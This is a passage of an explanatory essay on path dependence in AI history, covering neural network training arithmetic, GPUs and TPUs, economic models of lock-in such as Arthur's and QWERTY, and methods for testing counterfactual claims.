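# Path dependence in the development of AI hardware, research communities and the timeline to advanced AI

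## How AI came to depend on neural networks and graphics chips

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit examples. They run on graphics chips, which engineers first designed to draw video games, and on newer competing chips. Few people expected either development. Researchers largely gave up on neural networks twice, and Nvidia, which sells most of the graphics chips for AI, did not have AI particularly in mind when it opened those chips to other uses.

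A process is path-dependent if its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones, and not only on the merits of the options. For AI, the question is how different the chips, the research community and the date of advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most cognitive work) would be if particular events in this history had gone another way. Much of the answer depends on how well a method's arithmetic suits a chip.

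### Neural networks and training

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a newsletter history of the field, gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. It takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Two networks of the same shape can do completely different things because their parameters differ.

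Training is the search for good parameters, usually starting from random ones. The computer runs some examples through the network (the forward pass) and calculates the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then calculates the gradient, which describes, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Finally, it moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the cycle with new examples, sometimes trillions in all.

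Finding the gradients is the difficult part, because a weight in the middle of a network affects the output only through all the layers after it, and testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run for each. Backpropagation finds all the gradients in one backward pass. It begins at the final layer, where the effect on the loss is easy to calculate, and uses the chain rule from calculus to get each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it.

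### Why training is mostly matrix multiplication

Take a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs. Every output has its own weight for every input, so the weights form a grid of numbers, a matrix $W$, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. If $x$ is the row of inputs and $b$ a row of constants, the layer computes

$$y = xW^T + b$$

where $W^T$ is $W$ with its rows and columns swapped. In practice the computer handles a batch of examples together. Then $x$ is a matrix as well, with one row per example, and most of the layer's work is one matrix times another.

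*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) sets out the usual way to count this work. Multiplying a $p \times q$ matrix by a $q \times r$ matrix takes $2pqr$ operations, because each term needs a multiplication and an addition. For a batch of 100 examples in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the matrix multiplication takes 200 million operations, and adding the constants takes another 100,000.

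The backward sweep needs two more multiplications of the same size. One gives the gradients for the layer's weights and the other the gradients for its inputs, which the preceding layer needs to continue the sweep. This small layer takes about 600 million operations per training step in total. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) attributes over 90% of all operations in a language model with 30 billion parameters to layers of this kind.

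The counting rule shows roughly why the share is so high. Most current language models are transformers, a design that handles all positions of a text in parallel. Let $B$ be the number of texts in a batch, $s$ the length of each text and $h$ the width of the network, meaning how many numbers represent each position. The forward pass through one transformer layer then takes

$$24Bsh^2 + 4Bs^2h$$

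operations. The first term is multiplication by weight matrices. The second comes from comparing positions of the text with one another and combining the results, which is also matrix multiplication. The second is $s/6h$ times the first, so with texts of 2,000 positions and a width of 7,000 it adds only about 5%.

Matrix multiplication accounts for a smaller share of a neural network's training time than of its arithmetic. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, measured the training of one layer of BERT, an early transformer from Google, on Nvidia V100 chips. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations but 61% of the running time. The remaining time went to steps such as rescaling, which involve little arithmetic but fetch and store many numbers. Chips and software have changed since 2020, so the 61% figure may no longer hold. But the time spent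 moving data explains why designers of AI chips care about memory speed as well as arithmetic speed.

### Compute and the chips that supply it

The operations in these counts are floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. "Floating-point" means that the computer stores each number as an integer scaled by a power of a fixed base. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines floating-point operations more broadly than engineers usually do, since its definition also covers assigning a value.

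Compute is the total amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It is measured in FLOPs, unlike
 speed, which is measured in FLOPs per second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the largest training run known by mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs. A chip performing $10^{15}$ operations per second would need about 16,000 years to do that much, so developers divide the work among huge numbers of chips. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

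An ordinary computer's main chip, the central processing unit (CPU), is poorly suited to this work. Engineers design it to carry out one sequence of instructions (a thread) as fast as possible, and it runs a few tens of threads at once, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) runs thousands. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its programming guide explains that each thread on a GPU is slower but the total output is much greater, because more of the chip's transistors do arithmetic and fewer manage stored data and the flow of the program. In a video game, different parts of the chip can draw different areas of the screen at the same time. A matrix multiplication divides up just as easily, because each number in the result is its own sum of products and can be calculated without the others.

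Programs use a GPU through kernels, which are small, usually highly tuned programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. According to Nvidia's *Programming Model*, when a kernel starts, the GPU launches many threads, often millions, in blocks that it may run in any order. A kernel for matrix multiplication can therefore give each block its own part of the result to compute. Within a block, threads run in groups of 32 that perform the same instruction at the same time. If only half of a group takes a branch in the program, the other half sits idle. This makes GPUs very efficient at long stretches of identical arithmetic but inefficient at programs full of special cases. Most people who build neural networks never write kernels and instead use libraries of existing ones, many of which come from Nvidia.

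"Accelerator" is a broader term than "GPU" and covers any chip that speeds up AI calculations. Some accelerators were not developed from graphics chips. Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, is basically a matrix-multiplication core attached to fast memory, according to *How to Think About TPUs* in How To Scale Your Model, an online guide for engineers. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU* specifies that programs for a TPU must go through a compiler named XLA. Amazon and Huawei also design accelerators, and AMD sells GPUs that compete with Nvidia's.

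Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. The H100, an Nvidia GPU, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (calculations on low-precision numbers) by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The rates come from specifications, and a chip's performance in real work can differ.

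### From the perceptron to late 2026

Almost seventy years separate the first well-known trainable network from the systems of today.

- 1957: Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, devised the perceptron, a network with a single layer of trainable weights that could learn to sort inputs into two classes. Rosenblatt (1958) promised a machine capable of recognising its surroundings "without any human training or control".
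- Around 1970: Neural networks fell out of favour. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such networks can and cannot compute, in 1969, and Wenz (2017), in *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, describes a field that was ready to drop them entirely by the 1970s.
- 1986: David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which others had discovered before them. By the mid-1990s banks were processing cheques with neural networks that Yann LeCun had developed at Bell Labs.
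- Late 1990s and 2000s: Interest fell a second time, and many researchers moved to other methods, notably support vector machines, which had more elegant mathematics behind them. A student at Princeton in 2008, who later wrote the history in Understanding AI, came away from a lecture and a textbook with the impression that neural networks were a backwater.
- 2006: Nvidia announced CUDA, a software platform for running general calculations on its GPUs. Until then programmers had to disguise their calculations as graphics operations, as Peddie (2026), in *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing*, recalls.
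- 2012: Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network that they trained on two Nvidia gaming cards. The correct label was among its top five guesses 85% of the time, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner.
- 2017: A team at Google published the transformer. The leading design for language until then, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, read a text one step at a time.
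- 2018 to 2023: Developers trained ever larger transformers to predict text, and the results became known as large language models. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).
- Late 2026: Two large language models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, lead the index of general capability in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

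By May 2026 the world's AI chips added up to around 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Peddie overstates the industry's reliance on GPUs in writing that every large language model now depends on them. Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI attributes that lead to its TPUs. Broadcom, the chipmaker that supplies them, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the company has also begun to ship OpenAI's first chip. Graphics chips remain central to the industry, but a leading developer can now do much of its work without them.

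### Three separate questions

Asking whether this history could have gone differently can mean asking three things: whether the same outcome would have won in most other versions of history, whether it could have arrived earlier or later, and how much money, time and performance would be lost by abandoning it now. The answers may differ for neural networks, GPUs and Nvidia, because each could have won for different reasons.

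AlexNet's design differed little from that of the networks LeCun built in the 1990s. It had eight layers and 60 million parameters, compared with seven layers and 60,000 parameters in a network LeCun described in 1998. As Understanding AI points out, LeCun could not have trained a network as large as AlexNet in the early 1990s, because no chip was fast enough and nobody had collected enough labelled images. Neural networks may therefore have been bound to win once there was enough compute and data to train large ones.

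Even if that is right, the breakthrough could have come in a different year. The images came from ImageNet, a collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began in 2007. A few months in, a mentor warned her that she had taken the idea too far, but she carried on. Li and a graduate student calculated that labelling the pictures with student help would take more than 18 years. It took two, because they could hire people online through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks that Amazon had recently opened. Without that service, or if Li had heeded the warning, the same kind of network might have had its breakthrough some years later or on a different set of images.

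It does not determine the supplier either. AlexNet needed a fast, programmable parallel chip, and in 2012 that meant an Nvidia card running CUDA. Google has since shown that a chip not derived from graphics hardware can do the same sort of work. The cost to a laboratory of leaving Nvidia today depends on how much of its software relies on CUDA, how well the alternatives run the same models and whether it can get enough of the other chips. That cost would be the same whether or not Nvidia's early lead was an accident.

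## What path dependence is and how early events can decide an outcome

Many accidental leads disappear with time, but some grow until almost nothing can reverse them. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled how that happens in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, which he circulated in 1983, and he published the best-known version of the model in 1989. The 1983 paper introduces it with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Nobody prefers left or right, so at first there are cars on both sides. A dog running into the road at the right moment could decide which side happens to get well ahead. That side then becomes the safer choice, and soon everyone drives on it.

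### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The model has two new technologies, A and B, and a long line of people whose old machines are wearing out. When a machine fails, its owner has to choose A or B at once and keeps it from then on. There are two types of people in equal numbers: R-types naturally prefer A and S-types prefer B. Both types also gain from company, because a technology is worth more to the next person if more people have already chosen it. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers who have chosen each one so far. The payoffs, as laid out in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical note on the model, are:

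| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | $a_R + r n_A$ | $b_R + r n_B$ |
| S-type | $a_S + s n_A$ | $b_S + s n_B$ |

The fixed parts represent taste, so $a_R > b_R$ and $b_S > a_S$. The multipliers $r$ and $s$ are the amounts each earlier adopter adds. If they are positive, the technologies have increasing returns, meaning each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

An S-type gives up B for A once $a_S + s n_A$ exceeds $b_S + s n_B$, which happens when

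$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}.$$

Similarly, an R-type switches to B once B's lead exceeds $(a_R - b_R)/r$. Beyond either threshold, both types choose the leading technology, so its lead can only grow and the other technology never gets another customer.

Suppose R-types start with a payoff of 20 from A and 11 from B, S-types start with 10 from A and 15 from B, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its payoff. S-types then switch to A once it is three adopters ahead, and R-types switch to B once it is five ahead. Suppose also that there are three R-types and five S-types. If the R-types choose first, A is three ahead when the first S-type arrives, and all eight people choose A. If the S-types choose first, all eight choose B. The people, their tastes and the technologies are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes only from the order in which people choose.

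The order of adopters looks random only because an observer does not know when each machine will fail. Arthur defines "small events" as events outside the observer's knowledge. To this observer, A's lead is equally likely to go up or down by one with each adopter, until it reaches a threshold. With the numbers above, A wins five times in eight, because it needs a lead of only three while B needs five. The race lasts 15 adopters on average. The observer can be sure that one technology will take the market and can calculate the odds, but cannot predict which one will win.

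The winner also becomes harder to dislodge as its lead grows. When A is three ahead, an S-type prefers it by only 1 point, so a small subsidy for B would change their choice. When A is 20 ahead, they prefer it by 35 points. Economists call this lock-in, meaning that switching is so expensive or difficult that users stay with the current option even when another would serve them better.

Without increasing returns, the order of arrival stops mattering in the long run. If $r$ and $s$ are zero, people follow their own tastes and each technology's market share approaches half. If $r$ and $s$ are negative, a technology that gets too far ahead loses customers to the other one, and the market again ends up evenly split. Arthur's example of such diminishing returns is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites are used up.

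The all-or-nothing result depends on returns that keep rising. If both technologies stop improving at some point, they can share the market. The model also assumes that nobody owns A or B, that adopters cannot wait, and that their payoffs do not depend on later adopters. Arthur made these simplifications deliberately, but critics later based much of their case on them.

### The Pólya urn

A process can depend on its early history without ending in a monopoly. The standard example is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour.

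The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. The probability of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability of two blacks is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three reds among its four balls. This pattern continues, so after 98 draws, when the urn holds 100 balls, every number of reds from 1 to 99 is equally likely.

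Yet in any single run, the red share approaches a fixed value. With 100 balls in the urn, one more draw moves the share by less than a percentage point, and with 10,000 balls, by less than a hundredth of a point. The fixed value could be 12%, 50% or 93%, and nobody can predict it from the rules.

The early draws have most of the influence. Five reds in a row at the start leave six reds and one black, and from there the red share ends up below half in only one run in 64. Five reds in a row when the urn holds 500 of each colour move the share from 50% to 50.2%. (Some theorists would not call the urn path-dependent in the strictest sense, because the next draw depends on how many reds have come up and not on their order.)

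The urn can settle at any mixture because its feedback from popularity is weaker than in Arthur's model, where one side takes everything. The chance of adding a red equals red's current share, so a colour with 60% of the balls gets about 60% of the new ones and stays near 60%. If each colour's chance were instead proportional to the square of its number of balls, two reds and one black would give red a chance of 4/5 rather than 2/3, and one colour would eventually win every draw. The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, cites a theorem by Arthur and two colleagues under which one colour's share likewise goes to 100% if increasing returns have no upper limit.

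### Where increasing returns come from

Learning is one source of path dependence. Makers and users of a technology find its faults and fix them, so later customers get a better version than early ones did. Arthur notes that supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once real designs had been flying for a while.

Network effects are another. They occur when a product is worth more to each user because other people use it too. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of railways, which benefit from choosing the same track gauge as the lines they connect to.

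Fixed costs can have a similar result even when users don't directly benefit each other. A railway has to pay for its track however little freight it carries, so its cost per ton falls as traffic grows. Arthur imagines several countries where road and rail start out roughly equal. Well-timed lobbying might bring either road or rail enough extra freight to undercut the other, so different countries could end up with different systems.

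Expectations can matter even before an option has many users. People who think a standard will win may choose it to be compatible with everyone else later, and if enough of them do, it wins. Several of these sources often operate together. With Nvidia's CUDA, for example, each new user can add to both the stock of code and the number of trained programmers.

### The QWERTY keyboard

David's article made the typewriter the most famous example of path dependence. Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, filed for a patent in 1867 on a machine whose typebars tended to jam when struck in quick succession. He spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and made the last changes, which included moving R into the top row. That row then held every letter of TYPE WRITER, so that a salesman could impress customers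 by quickly typing the name.

QWERTY's early lead was small. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals were appearing that had no typebars to jam. Some of them came with the "Ideal" keyboard, which put the letters DHIATENSOR in one row, enough to write over 70% of English words. But by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY, just as the mechanical reason for it was disappearing.

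David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which its inventors adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. A typist's training now had to match the machine's keyboard, so each employer who bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY training slightly more valuable, and each typist with that training made QWERTY machines a better purchase. Typists could not easily relearn their skill, but manufacturers could rearrange the keys cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

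David also argued that the industry had settled on the wrong system. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a different layout in 1932. David reports that US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) rejected this part of the story in *The Fable of the Keys*. They reviewed records of typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. Most of the claims for the rival layout originated with Dvorak, who owned the patent and was the Navy's chief expert on time and motion during its wartime study.

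If they are right, QWERTY is not a bad standard that survived, but that doesn't mean it was bound to win. If touch typing had developed around the Ideal keyboard, that layout might be the standard now, and typists might be no better or worse off. So the dispute is mainly about whether the outcome did any harm, and most of David's account of how QWERTY won could still be correct.

Some experimental evidence also gives reason to doubt that bad standards survive. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested in 2009 how likely people in laboratory markets were to stay with an inferior product, and found no lasting cases. But people in a laboratory have not spent years learning to use one product, and David's explanation relies heavily on that kind of investment.

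### Three degrees of path dependence

In a later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis complain that writers on the subject fail to distinguish between three claims of very different strength. They illustrate the three claims with the contest between two videotape formats, Sony's Beta and VHS, which VHS won.

- First-degree path dependence: an early choice has lasting effects, but they do no harm. This would be the case if the two formats were equally good and chance picked VHS.
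- Second-degree path dependence: people choose sensibly given what they know, and later regret it. Perhaps Beta had more potential, but nobody could have known that at the time.
- Third-degree path dependence: a better option was known and there was a feasible way of getting it, but the market went the other way or stayed where it was.

Only the third claim conflicts with standard economics, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rarely true, because anyone who knows of a better option can usually make money from it. They discuss an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from B, although B would be better for everyone once more than thirty people had adopted it. Each adopter picks A, whatever order they arrive in, so this is lock-in without path dependence. But someone who knew the figures could buy the rights to B, sell it cheaply to the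 first customers and recover the money from later ones. If nobody knew the figures, choosing A was not an avoidable mistake.

The history of videotape does not support the popular story that a worse format won by luck. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 with one-hour tapes and had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. VHS used a larger cassette that held more tape, and the machines RCA began selling in the summer of 1977 could record for four hours. Within months, VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Betamax's picture was not clearly better. In four reviews, Consumer Reports preferred VHS twice and Betamax once, and found no difference in the other.

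Liebowitz and Margolis set a very demanding test for market failure. They treat the cost of getting everyone to switch together like any other cost, so if coordination is too expensive, they count the existing standard as efficient. That seems a reasonable rule for deciding whether a government should intervene. It is less useful for working out how differently history could have gone, since an outcome can depend on an early accident even if nobody at the time acted foolishly.

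Another problem is harder to solve. Arthur had suggested that electric cars might have been the wiser choice around 1900, because a century of work on batteries could have made them better than petrol cars. Liebowitz and Margolis call this "hypothetical path dependence" and point out that nobody can prove or refute it, because nobody knows what the missing research would have found. Engineering studies can reduce the uncertainty a little. For example, Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam system for cars could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. The fact that electric cars now compete with petrol ones shows that batteries could get much better, but not that more money would have produced good ones by 1930.

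### The same market run eight times

Nobody can rerun the 1890s to see whether QWERTY wins again, but in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created a small market and ran it several times in parallel.

Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and then choose whether to download it. Two experiments on the site had 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers. In each experiment the researchers sent a random fifth of the visitors to an "independent" version of the site, which listed only the names of the bands and songs. They assigned the rest at random to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where visitors could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began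 with no downloads, and visitors did not know about the other worlds. In the first experiment the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a list with the most popular songs at the top.

The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group, where nobody could follow anyone else. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in this group. The results also varied widely from world to world. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th out of 48 for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another, as Watts writes in a magazine article, *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*.

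Some of this variation was bound to occur, because 700 people do not download many songs. To account for this, Salganik and colleagues split the independent group into random halves a thousand times and measured how much the halves differed. The eight worlds differed from one another more than the halves did, and outcomes were less predictable in the second experiment, where each song's popularity was more conspicuous.

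Quality limited the effect of chance, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere. A song in the top five for quality had a 50% chance of finishing in the top five, compared with about 10% for a song picked at random. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) found much the same with 2,930 people from a very different population, most of them older. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a further experiment with 12,207 people, in which the researchers inverted the popularity ranking and the false popularity of most songs became real over time.

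The 50% figure should not be applied to chips or algorithms. Music Lab had no learning effects, because a song does not improve when more people download it, and no switching costs, because a listener does not have to give up one song to get another. Both would tend to strengthen an early lead. On the other hand, engineers can measure how fast a chip is, whereas a teenager choosing among 48 unknown bands has little to go on before listening except what other people chose.

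### Telling path dependence from a better option

An option can take the whole market through luck or because it is better, so its final market share is little evidence that it was the better option to begin with. Its superiority today is also weak evidence, because it has had years of improvement that its rivals missed. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) raise the possibility that transformers outperform an older kind of network in image recognition partly because researchers put more effort into them.

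A more informative comparison uses the options as they were when people chose between them, or after both had received similar amounts of investment. Tests on people who have never used either option also help, because they separate quality from habit. So do trials in which nobody can see what others have picked, as in Music Lab's independent group.

Another useful sign is whether the winner had to overcome a rival's head start. VHS did, and it probably could not have done so without offering buyers something they wanted. Path dependence is more likely if an option was ahead before it was better, or kept its position after its original advantage had gone. There should also be evidence that costs fell or benefits rose as more people used the option, and that its early lead came from something other than merit.

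Comparing separate markets is the closest we can get to rerunning history. If the same option wins in places that developed independently, merit is the more likely explanation, while early events probably mattered if different options win in similar places. Independent places are hard to find, though. Arthur counted 45 countries with Roman-alphabet languages, of which only three had a standard alternative to QWERTY, but these countries amount to only one trial if the keyboard spread from one to the others. VHS won in the United States, Europe and Japan, which is better evidence, although some of the same companies competed in all three.

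Showing that the outcome was also an avoidable mistake requires evidence from that period that somebody knew, or could have found out, that another option was better, and that choosing or switching to it would have been worth the cost.

Even good data may leave room for argument. Basketball has detailed statistics on every player, yet sociologists disagree about whether players get into the NBA's All-Star game partly because they have been in it before. Thomas Biegert, Michael Kühhirt and Wim Van Lancker maintain that they do in a March 2026 reply to two critics of their earlier study, which appears on Sociological Science's *Cumulative Advantage* page.

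## How a claim about an alternative history can be tested

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some past event had been different, for example that neural networks would have taken five more years to catch on without AlexNet. Nobody can observe that alternative history, so the evidence has to be indirect. It can come from reasoning about a small change to the historical record, from prices, from people who had the same idea independently, from communities that lost contact with each other, from the capacity of old machines, or from rerunning part of the history.

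### Changing one event

The simplest approach is to alter a single event, keep everything else as close to the record as possible and trace the consequences. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, two scholars of world politics, proposed six criteria for doing this in 1996, which Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, discusses one by one:

- Clarity: state exactly which event changes and which outcome it should affect.
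- Logical consistency: the steps between the two must fit together and must not rule out the altered event.
- Historical consistency: change as few well-established facts as possible.
- Theoretical consistency: the steps should agree with well-established theory.
- Statistical consistency: they should also agree with well-established statistical patterns.
- Projectability: the same reasoning should have other implications that somebody can check against real evidence.

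A claim about an alternative history is unclear unless it specifies how the change came about. Virmajoki gives the example of eating oatmeal for breakfast. If there had been no oatmeal because nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either, but if the children had finished the oatmeal, Virmajoki would have eaten bread. "AI without the transformer" is unclear in the same way. It could mean that Google kept the design secret, that the team finished it a year later or that nobody thought of it, and each of these would lead to a different history.

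In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2000) uses the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 to illustrate a small change. A first attempt that day had failed, and Gavrilo Princip got a clear shot only because the procession took a wrong turn and the archduke's car stopped in front of him. If the drivers had kept to the planned route, the archduke would probably have gone home alive. But a world without nuclear weapons would need a different century of physics. Lebow calls this a "miracle" counterfactual, which can be useful for testing a theory but doesn't show how easily history could have gone another way. In the history of AI, Fei-Fei Li giving up on ImageNet after her mentor's warning would be a small change, while a world in which nobody wanted video games would be close to a miracle.

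The effects of even a small change become hard to follow after a few steps. If an argument has five steps and each has a 50% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 3% chance of being right. Lebow points out that this doesn't make the actual outcome inevitable. We can be fairly sure that history would have been different and still have no idea how.

The imagined change may also have side effects that undo the argument. Someone might argue that if Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, which he narrowly lost, he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But he would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and then there might have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in. Later events may also bring history back to its old course. Two historians whom Lebow cites think that Spain could have conquered England in 1588,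 but that the English would have thrown the Spanish out fairly soon.

Experts' judgements of such arguments depend on the wording of the question. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign-policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and also when every more violent outcome became impossible. The two questions are logically the same, but the experts saw considerably more room for chance when answering the second. In another experiment, experts thought the outcome less inevitable if they had read about three moments when the crisis might have turned out differently, and less still if they had also read arguments for why each was plausible. So although hindsight makes the past look too certain, a vivid list of near misses, such as a history of AI full of lucky meetings, may make it look too accidental.

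### Comparing a technology with its best substitute

Tracing events can show that an outcome might have been different without showing how much it mattered. In the 1960s the economic historian Robert Fogel tried to measure how much railways had mattered to American economic growth, when most historians considered them indispensable. He reasoned that universal use does not prove great value. If railways had been slightly cheaper than canals and otherwise just as good, they would have taken all the traffic but saved the country almost nothing. Similarly, a chip that nearly everyone buys could be only slightly better than the alternatives.

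Fogel's measure is the social saving, which Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines as the extra amount society would have to pay to do the same things without the innovation:

$$\text{social saving} = (P_0 - P_1) \times Q$$

Here $P_1$ is the price with the innovation, $P_0$ the price of the best alternative and $Q$ the quantity that people use with the innovation. If a million people each pay \$8 for something that would otherwise cost \$10, the saving is \$2 million.

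The estimated effect of a technology can depend heavily on the alternative chosen for comparison. In Fogel's early figures for 1890, railways saved more than a third of national income if the only other option was horse-drawn wagons. If boats could carry farm goods between regions, the saving on that trade was about 1%, which Fogel later revised to 0.6%. Savings on shorter journeys from farms to local markets added 2.1%, for a total of 2.7% of national output. Almost half of this total came from assuming that farmland more than 40 miles from navigable water would have become worthless. Fogel then made a rough allowance for other freight and put the upper limit at 4.7%. In a review of Fogel's book, Lance Davis used the result to calculate that, without railways, the United States would have reached its income per person of 1 January 1890 by 31 March of that year.

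The formula tends to exaggerate the gain, because it assumes that people would have bought just as much at the old price. Leunig calculates that if a price falls to a tenth and spending stays the same (so people buy ten times as much), the real benefit to buyers is only 26% of the social saving. The same problem arises in estimating the gain from GPUs, because without them researchers would have run fewer or smaller experiments rather than paid ten times as much to run all the same ones on other chips.

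But the formula leaves out effects on the rest of the economy. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, studied manufacturing, where an extra dollar spent on workers and materials typically produced more than a dollar of output. Railways encouraged factories to expand, so removing them would also have removed this extra output. With the American population held fixed, the loss in 1890 is 5.5% on top of Fogel's 2.7%. If the population is allowed to shrink, because fewer immigrants would have come to a poorer country, the loss is 27%.

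Most of the gap between the 2.7% and 27% estimates comes from different assumptions about what could change. Anyone estimating how much AI would have lost without GPUs therefore has to decide whether the same people and money would still have gone into the field.

Fogel also suggested that without railways people would have had a strong reason to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected, as Lebow reports, that a society able to build cars would almost certainly have built railways as well. The objection doesn't affect Fogel's figures, which are based on boats and wagons. But it does apply to anyone who argues that engineers would have built something like the TPU years earlier if there had been no GPUs, who needs to explain why those engineers couldn't have built GPUs.

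### The same discovery made twice

If several people make a discovery independently, removing one of them would seem to change little. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases by 1961, according to an article by Brian Potter on the blog (Roughly) Daily. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and a fair number of researchers are also paying attention to the problem. An unfashionable field may not meet this last condition, even if it has the knowledge and tools.

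One difficulty is deciding what counts as the same discovery. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, requires only that the theories or inventions be "similar". Kelly (2010) quotes Ogburn and Thomas on the steamboat, which had five claimants, and on the electric railway, which had at least six. If a steamboat is any boat that moves by steam, perhaps it did have five inventors, but each boat and engine had only one. So a multiple discovery is evidence of convergence only for the features that the versions share. Those shared features also need to be identified for backpropagation and other machine learning ideas that several people found.

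The lists also leave out all the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that try to count both kinds. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was around 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in one database, more than one team had worked out the same structure in 2.9% of cases. Only about 0.02% of successful US patent applications were involved in disputes at the patent office over who was first.

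If there is a 2–3% chance each year that someone else will think of and publish an abandoned idea, the chance that it is still missing after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. With a 10% chance each year, it falls to 12%. The yearly chance for important ideas is probably closer to 10%, because more people look for them. In the structural biology data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy concludes that ideas are most at risk of being lost when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are working on them at the time.

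The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has argued that chance alone can produce many multiple discoveries. Suppose that many people each have a small chance of making a given discovery, so that on average one person makes it within some period. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution. Nobody makes the discovery in 37% of cases, one person does in 37%, and two or more do in 26%. About four in ten of the discoveries made would therefore be multiple, even though more than a third of the possible discoveries would not be made at all.

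### What happens when one group disappears

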